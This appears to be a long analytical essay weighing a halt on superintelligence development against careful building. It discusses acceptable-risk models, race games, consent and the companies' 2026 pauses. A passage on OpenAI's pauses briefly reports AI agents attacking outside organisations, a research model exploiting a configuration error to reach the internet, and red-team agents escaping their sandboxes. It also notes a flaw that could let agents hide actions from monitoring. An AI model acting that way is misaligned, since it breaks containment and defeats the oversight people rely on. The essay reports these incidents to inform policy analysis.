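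Even infinite wealth would not change Ruth's mind. On Jones's numbers with γ of 2, a year of life at today's income has a utility of 6, and utility cannot exceed 7 however high income rises. If incomes would otherwise stay flat, raising everyone to that maximum would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume a γ above 1 partly to avoid such results.

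Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra money does. If AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% for γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ of 3. Someone who has little use for more money may still want to live longer. Ruth could change her position without changing her values if she came to expect AI to extend lives this much.

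The planner in these models cannot wait for AI to become safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk, and only then apply calculations like his. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases where it was not in the original results.

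### What a smaller risk is worth spending on

People who reject a shutdown may still want to spend a great deal on safety. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares such spending with what the United States effectively spent during the Covid-19 pandemic.

His earlier model values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth roughly $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption. Spread over ten years, that is a quarter of consumption each year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the risk entirely. A programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or 2.5% of consumption each year for ten years.

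This counts only the lives of people now alive. A 1% risk is below all the limits given above for Jones's second model, so on those assumptions his planner would adopt the AI if the only alternative were never to have it. The planner would also pay heavily to make the AI safer first, if money could do that.

### Bostrom and the people who would die waiting

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to start the debate about extinction, makes a more detailed case for weighing the lives superintelligence could save against those it could end. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for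 a disease that is otherwise fatal.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

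(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

The limit on acceptable risk also depends on whether a year of life a thousand years from now is valued as highly as next year. Bostrom tests a discount rate of 3%, meaning that each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before. By his formulas, 1,400 expected years are then worth about 33 years and 40 expected years about 18, so the limit drops to around 44%. If more safety work could not reduce the risk, a person who thinks it is 50% would launch without the discount but not with it.

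Usually safety work would reduce it, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. Waiting makes the launch safer, but 2.5% of people die in each year of delay in his model. The tables in the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for a range of initial risks. These are some of the results without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its level | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
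|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom also thinks that a pause would be most useful after developers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not recommend a policy on this basis, and he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. For example, it might exempt the military,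 or let chips and algorithms improve so much that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for speed, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65. By the paper's reasoning, someone his age has more to gain from an early launch than a younger person.

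In the comments on the online edition, one reader objected that the calculation counts only existing people's desire for long and pleasant lives, and leaves out their desire for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately.

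A third reader defended the assumption. People have fewer children than ever and mostly argue about policies that affect the living, and in one survey participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it most directly. But this is weak evidence that people would accept the end of humanity in return for a chance at longer lives. It mainly suggests that they seldom think about the distant future, though they may still care strongly about it.

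Another objection arises because Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Since life expectancy is an average, the formula then gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Few people who accept the first gamble would accept the second trade. Jones notes a related problem with his planner, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, though many people think extinction is worse.

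### Giving weight to future generations

On the impersonal view, people who might exist in the future count as well. Extinction would then be far worse than the deaths of the eight billion or so people now alive, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay takes up only 1/100,000 of its future. The delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that fraction, even if many people now alive die during it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely.

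Waiting forever is still risky, because something else may destroy humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background danger against the risk from launching AI. By Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety falls to the level of the yearly background risk. Suppose the launch risk is 10% and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting is then worthwhile if each year lowers the launch risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points. In Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only existing people, a year of waiting would have to lower the launch risk by about 2.2 percentage points.

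Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

Jones found that if AI brings only wealth, caring more about the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, future generations gain from that too, and with a low enough discount rate the planner in his model accepts risks above 90%. This second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If humanity could develop the same life-extending medicine a few decades later at a lower risk, nearly all future generations would still benefit, and concern for them would again favour waiting.

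#### Whether delay needs more than utilitarianism

Many people who support delay belong to or draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their usual argument is broadly utilitarian, aiming for the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Some dissenters within the movement say that the argument also depends on an unstated preference for the human species for its own sake, which strict utilitarians reject. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, but an AI that did so might build its own, and if AIs can have experiences or preferences that matter morally, a great deal of well-being might remain. Anyone who still regards nearly all future value as lost seems to hold that preference.

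The dissenters regard the death of everyone alive as a disaster, but one roughly as bad as a person-affecting view implies. Like Bostrom, they add that delay also causes deaths among people alive today.

One reply is that AIs may not be conscious, in which case a world run by them might contain no well-being. Another is that their aims could lead them to build a civilisation containing little that anyone would value. The dissenters accept that either claim could support a utilitarian case for delay, but they say that people who make this case seldom give evidence for either claim. Since nobody knows much about the inner lives of future AIs, they think the uncertainty could count for or against delay.

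Other defenders of delay admit that they value human civilisation and that this isn't strict utilitarianism. They think people share far more with their grandchildren than with a machine, and have inherited obligations to pass the world on. Their position is consistent, and the case for delay then rests on ordinary attachments as well as total well-being.

Let f be the expected value of a future run by AIs that had replaced humans, as a share of the value of a human future. If f is 50%, extinction destroys half as much value as the usual argument claims. That loss is still vast, and the case for a ten-year delay hardly changes. Even if f is 90%, the loss is large enough to outweigh the harm from a short delay. The dissenters' argument removes the long-term case only if f is very close to 100% or above it. Because f is an average over possible AIs, including those that feel nothing, uncertainty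 about AI minds is not by itself a reason to set it that high.

### Precaution and fixed limits

All these calculations multiply probabilities by values. People who distrust either set of numbers may prefer a rule that does not require them.

The best-known rule is the precautionary principle. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) take it to mean roughly that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when serious harm is possible and delay may be irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Druzin signed the 2023 extinction statement, so this is one signatory's view of what follows from the statement.

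The precautionary principle requires only that a danger be credible, so it applies whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. This makes it useful when people cannot agree on a figure. But it does not settle how strict the measures should be, and a licensing system might satisfy it as well as a ban. It can also support arguments both for and against a halt. If enforcing a halt might lead to a war or a permanent police state, those harms are also serious and hard to reverse, so a cautious person still has to compare the dangers.

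A fixed limit is more definite. A government might forbid any AI system with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, whatever benefits its makers expect. A 1% risk is 100 times that limit and a 10% risk is 1,000 times it, so both would be forbidden. A 5% limit would allow the 1% risk but still forbid the 10% risk. Unlike a fixed limit, Jones's cutoffs rise with the expected benefits.

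Supporters of a limit on extinction risk have to justify the number they chose, and critics can always describe a benefit large enough to make it look foolish. Someone must also estimate the risk, and no current method could show that a new kind of AI has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Requiring developers to prove that they were under the limit would therefore amount to a ban until the science improved, while requiring regulators to prove that developers were over it might stop nothing.

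| Approach | At a 1% risk | At a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, nearly logarithmic utility, no health gains | Adopt | Adopt |
| Jones, γ of 2, no health gains | Adopt | Do not adopt |
| Jones, γ of 2, death rate halved | Adopt | Adopt |
| Bostrom, existing people only, risk falling by half each year | Launch at once | Wait about 19 months |
| Great weight on all future generations | Wait while waiting makes humanity's survival likelier | The same |
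| Precautionary principle | Take preventive measures | The same |
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | Forbid | Forbid |

Bostrom's tables have no column for a 10% risk, so the 19 months come from applying his formula.

### Who may accept the risk

A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody has a comparable way to ask humanity for consent to build superintelligence. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper's surgery analogy leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that people can study the tradeoffs without settling who should decide, and that the real decision will probably be made through processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". His reply is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone permission to act on the result.

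The people at risk would disagree about whether to accept it. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, and the young and comfortable to gain most from waiting. Jones also thinks poor people would be more willing to gamble, because extra money would help them more. Binder points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, because they ignore the loss of future generations. So the willingness of an AI company's head to risk his own life is weak evidence that other people should risk theirs. He may also expect profit and fame that they will not share.

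Requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost any risky technology. It would also count against delay, since an 80-year-old who hopes that AI will cure her has not agreed to wait. Supporters of delay can answer that putting people in a new danger is morally different from failing to rescue them from an old one. On that view, a developer needs permission to launch, but a government needs much less permission to make the developer wait. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this distinction because it counts a death the same way whatever its cause.

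Societies already let factories and airlines impose small risks on people who never agreed to them. The usual justification is that a public authority set the rules, the people at risk share the benefits, and victims or their families can claim compensation. This justification applies poorly to an extinction risk, because nobody would be left to compensate and no existing electorate includes everyone affected. American voters could accept the risk of launching an AI system for themselves, but people in Nigeria would bear the same risk without having voted. Children and future generations could not vote in any country.

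Druzin and colleagues place the duty to protect life on states, which suggests that companies should not decide by themselves whether to take the risk, but leaves open what states should decide. A person who cares mainly about consent might object to a company taking a 1% risk on its own authority but accept the same risk if an international body with broad support approved it. Such a person would want governments to have the power to refuse a launch, but might be undecided about whether they should use it.

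## Stopping alone and stopping together

The most common reply to "then shut it down" is that one company's exit would leave AI to its rivals, some less careful. Defenders of the signatories made this argument within days of the 2023 exchange, calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped. On this view, a company head can fully believe the extinction statement and still keep the data centres running, because only an agreement or a law that binds everyone would help.

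People say the same about countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by arguing that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The reply claims that rivals would carry on, which is easy to believe, and that a company that stays in the race makes the world no more dangerous than if it left. A small game shows how much the reply depends on the second claim.

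### A race between two companies

In this example, two AI companies each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. The payoffs in the table are invented. L is again the loss from extinction, this time in the same units as a company's gain from racing.

| What happens | Company's gain | Risk of extinction | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3 | 20% | 3 − 0.20L |
| It races alone | 10 | 10% | 10 − 0.10L |
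| It stops and the rival races | 0 | 10% | −0.10L |
| Both stop | 0 | 2% | −0.02L |

Two developers racing each other are more dangerous than one here because each cuts corners to stay ahead. The 2% risk that remains when both stop comes from anyone else who might build the same thing, such as a government.

If the rival races, joining in earns a company 3 and raises the risk by ten percentage points, which is worthwhile only if 3 is more than 0.10L, meaning L is below 30. If the rival stops, racing alone earns 10 and raises the risk by eight points, which is worthwhile if L is below 125. Both companies prefer a joint stop to a joint race if 0.18L is more than 3, meaning L is above about 17.

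| L | Best choice if the rival races | Best choice if the rival stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Race | Race | Both race, and both like this better than a joint stop |
| About 17 to 30 | Race | Race | Both race, though both would prefer a joint stop |
| 30 to 125 | Stop | Race | Each does best by doing the opposite of the other |
| Above 125 | Stop | Stop | Both stop without any agreement |

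This is a prisoner's dilemma only when L is between about 17 and 30. Between 30 and 125 it is a game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each company wants the other to stop, so each has a reason to convince the other that it never will. If neither stops, they end up in the joint race, which is the worst result for both at these values of L.

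If L is above 125, a company should stop even if its rival doesn't. At that point extinction is 12.5 times as bad as winning the race alone is good, and most people who call extinction a global priority presumably think it is much worse than that. Doubling every gain in the game would double every cutoff, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases as well as make money might have a higher one. Still, the reply in its simple form is weakest for the people who care most about extinction. They are right that the rival would carry on, but joining in would raise the risk from 10% to 20%.

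### When the rival is more careless

The reply works if the rival is so careless that its racing alone carries a 25% risk of extinction instead of 10%. A company that stops then gets −0.25L, while one that joins the race still gets 3 − 0.20L. Joining is better however large L is, because the company earns 3 and also lowers the risk by five percentage points.

More generally, let q be the risk if the rival races alone. Joining is better when

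q > 0.20 − 3/L

q has to be above 17% at an L of 100 and above 19.7% at an L of 1,000. So for someone who gives extinction that much weight, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the company's presence makes the race safer.

If each company thinks the other is the careless one, they face a prisoner's dilemma for every L from about 17 to 125. Above 125 the game becomes one of trust: each would stop if it were sure the other would, but would otherwise race. A verified agreement would then be enough to stop both, while persuading either company that extinction is even worse would not make it stop first. They can't both be right about which of them is careless, but their choices depend only on what they believe.

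RogerDearnaley made this kind of case for Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He supposes there is roughly an 80% chance of things going right if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does, and concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet. But these figures depend on who wins the race, and Anthropic could join it and lose. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of winning, joining would lower the risk from 40% to about 33%. If its joining also made everyone hurry enough to add seven percentage points to the risk, the benefit would be gone.

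Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are careful. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked outside organisations, mostly during tests of the models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but these incidents do not show a difference large enough to justify joining a race.

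### Two formal models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the classic model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability one minus its team's safety level.

Suppose two equally capable teams both choose a safety level of 0.8 and care a great deal about who wins. Either could guarantee a win by dropping to 0.79. The other would then drop to 0.78, and so on down to zero. A lead helps only up to a point. If the leader's extra capability is worth 0.2, and its rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.2 and still win, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival values losing without a disaster half as much as winning,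 the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4.

Roussel and colleagues describe another result from the model, that teams skimp more on safety when they know too much about each other's progress. Publishing measurements of progress without an agreement could therefore make a race worse, although inspectors would need much the same measurements to enforce an agreement.

In the classic model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. The model leaves out people who would rather lose than risk everyone's death, which helps explain why its conclusions are so pessimistic. Roussel and colleagues include this preference in a game where two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the harm from losing control of superintelligence much higher.

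If that harm is great enough, both states do best by pausing. Under other conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In other cases, both race because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, or the leading state pauses while the trailing one races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence. It is hardest to sustain when the two states are almost level.

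That is a useful answer to anyone who thinks a moratorium must go against a state's self-interest, but it is much weaker evidence that a moratorium is likely. The model assumes that a pause removes all risk, which would require that nobody cheats and no third country continues development. The paper says that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, and that a policy can be in a state's interest and still fail because there is no way to verify it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

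Roussel and colleagues argue that the prospects are improving because people increasingly think that losing control would be very costly. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China believe. Their model also contains a reason for pessimism that they don't develop. Confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, and that confidence grew among many forecasters during 2026. So the same news could make leaders both more afraid of losing control and more eager to win the race.

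### "Someone else will do it"

Company heads and researchers often put the coordination reply more simply, saying "if I don't build it, someone else will." The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did the research, but says it would go on just as well without him.

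The argument that quitting is pointless because someone else would do the same work is now usually called the replaceability argument. If it is right, quitting doesn't change the probability of extinction, so even a small personal disadvantage is reason enough to stay. But the argument holds only if the replacement is nearly perfect. That may be true for someone who leaves a large company, but not for a company that leads the field, because its rivals would need time to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which makes sense only if such a lead is worth something. If the leader is three months ahead, its exit might delay the most advanced AI by up to three months, which would make a difference but wouldn't solve the problem.

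Glover also looked at harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On their next visit, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice what any one bandit takes, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a share in a harm counts even when it is too small to notice. By the same reasoning, if an exit lowered the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, 800,000 of the world's eight billion lives.

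The replaceability argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument about careless rivals, although the same people often use both. If a company's rivals would build the same AI just as safely, then neither leaving nor staying affects safety, and the company's only reason to stay is its own gain. If its rivals would build AI more dangerously, the company has a better reason to stay, but it also has to show that its presence lowers the overall risk.

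### Wanting a rule for everyone

Someone can consistently want a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone. A fisherman may vote for a catch limit because the fish are running out, and still fish as usual until the limit applies to the other boats. In the first version of the game, at an L of 20, each company gets −0.4 if both stop and −1 if both race, while a company that is left behind gets −2. A company with those payoffs should campaign for a ban but keep racing until there is one.

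The argument holds only for someone who really ranks the outcomes in that order. At an L of 200 in the same game, being left behind (−20) is better than a joint race (−37), so a company that waited for a rule before stopping would be acting against its own stated values. A company's claim to want a rule is also hard to believe if it works to prevent one.

Anthropic took a conditional position of this kind in June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The newsletter, a critic of the company, has since objected that Anthropic will never have to keep such a pledge, because one of its rivals will always refuse. It is fair to object that the pledge commits Anthropic to little. But if all the leading companies made the same pledge and could check on one another, they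 would all have to stop, so the pledge has some value as an invitation to the others to join.

By November, Amodei was instead calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason is about competition. If he thinks the other two are enough on their own to reject a pause, he would oppose one even if every country joined it, and the coordination reply would not explain his position. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, presumes that Amodei does think this and asks him to say so.

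Amodei added that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it commits him to stopping alone in at least one case. It fits the game fairly well, since a company that cannot make AI safe can probably no longer claim that taking part lowers the risk. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

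### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the new version replaced this promise with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

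This is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed, or at least wanted to be free to do, but weak evidence about whether a company can slow down alone, because Anthropic gave up the promise without first trying a pause. Kaplan's argument was also about commitments made in advance. A company might reasonably refuse to promise a pause in conditions it cannot foresee and still decide to pause when the time comes. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly that over the rest of the year.

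| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its model Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | One kind of training for its latest models | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |
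| November onwards | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped each time in response to a specific problem. It announced the August pause after finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. In late September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1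 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

OpenAI's rivals carried on while it stopped for 11 days, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of that period, on 22 September. OpenAI still remained one of the leading companies, so it is possible for a company to stop briefly without dropping out of the race. Eleven days is much too short to tell whether it could stop for a year.

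OpenAI used the September pause to argue for coordination. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the post said the pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. The pause plausibly did set the company back, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, and the news report gives no figure.

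#### Anthropic's delay and waiting rule

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

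This was a partial halt. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued, but that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If "a few months" means three, the delay could use up nearly half of a lead over an American rival, but it would use up only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. So for delays of this length, the pressure comes mainly from other American companies, all of which one government could regulate. The usual argument about China applies much more to a pause of several years.

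A delay also sets a company back further as AI progress speeds up. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped all such work for six weeks would give up as much progress as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier. Anthropic gave up less than that because it kept working on other projects.

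The waiting rule is a smaller step. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. One would expect this from a company that thinks restraint is valuable but puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals don't share it, and much the same from a company that wants credit for restraint while giving up little.

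Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, the longest hold on the list. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. By his account, a company can give up months of advantage without its competitors doing the same. Anthropic still completed the largest stock market listing on record in November. But holding back a release is easier than holding back training, because the company can still use the finished model in its own work.

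These episodes show that a company can slow down alone, but not whether one could stop for long enough to matter. They also provide almost no evidence about whether a longer stop would make extinction less likely, since that depends on what rivals would build in the meantime.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but almost everything else in this record rests on the companies' own word. Tech Trenches points out in its newsletter on the November essay that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle.

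The one piece of better evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. The prospectus doesn't show how long the delay will last or what Anthropic would have done without it.

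The 14-day rule is harder to check. It exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Much research could be classified either way, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the new model.

Outsiders have slightly more evidence about OpenAI, but not much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

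Independent evaluators working inside the companies could confirm dates and inspect records. Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise, so one company's example can sometimes influence another. Mowshowitz says neither has in practice given the full access it promised. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

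This secrecy matters a great deal for stopping together, because a company that would stop if its rivals did has little reason to slow down when it cannot verify that they have. It matters less for a company that stops alone, since its delay may lower the risk even if no one can check it.

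## The argument for building AI in order to make it safer

Besides citing competition, Anthropic and OpenAI claim that building AI carefully is one of the best ways to make it safe. If they are right, someone who believes in the risk can reject lines 4 and 6 of the argument for a shutdown, because a halt would take away the means of lowering the risk, and careful building would do better than a halt.

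### Whether care can make the risk small

In his November essay, Amodei recalls wondering, long before he founded Anthropic, whether to work on AI at all. He thought the size of the risk depends on what developers do, and disagreed with people who pictured building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He concludes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

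Much of this is hard to dispute. Mowshowitz, who rejects the conclusion, agrees that developers can make the risks much worse through mistakes, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But even if care greatly reduces the risk, the remaining risk could still be high. If reckless development carried a 40% chance of extinction and the most careful development possible today carried 15%, Amodei would be right that choices matter enormously, but many people would still refuse to accept a 15% chance.

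He therefore needs the stronger claim that careful developers can get the risk very low in the time they have. He offers little evidence for it, and Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. If he is right, care is a reason to build slowly or later, and it does not justify building now if the lowest risk developers can currently reach is higher than the risk of waiting for better methods.

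Amodei adds that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on this argument even more. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's September essay of the same name, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as saying that cyber defence against other powerful AI systems is the main argument left for scaling AI up. But this is a version of the race argument, because if everyone stopped scaling, defenders would need only enough AI to cope with the systems that already exist.

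### Learning from capable models

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time if the industry had paused in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Slowing down to work on their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

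This reason holds only if strong models reveal dangers that weaker ones cannot, and some evidence suggests that they do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. Its earlier models were less persistent, so studying them for longer would probably not have revealed the same problems.

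That is a good argument for having built the models of 2026, but a weaker one for building their successors. Researchers can study a finished model without anyone training a stronger one, and if current models are an almost endless gold mine, they have plenty to study. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. If he and Amodei are both right, researchers now have models that are worth studying and cannot yet kill everyone, which they did not have in 2023, and this would be a very good time to stop training stronger models and study the current ones.

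Amodei supports pacing AI development, which he says does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he has in mind, including more testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

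Anthropic's own steps would gain much less than a year. Lifland's group estimates that its 14-day waiting rule, if the company followed it throughout the coming period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei's plan relies on coordination to gain the remaining time.

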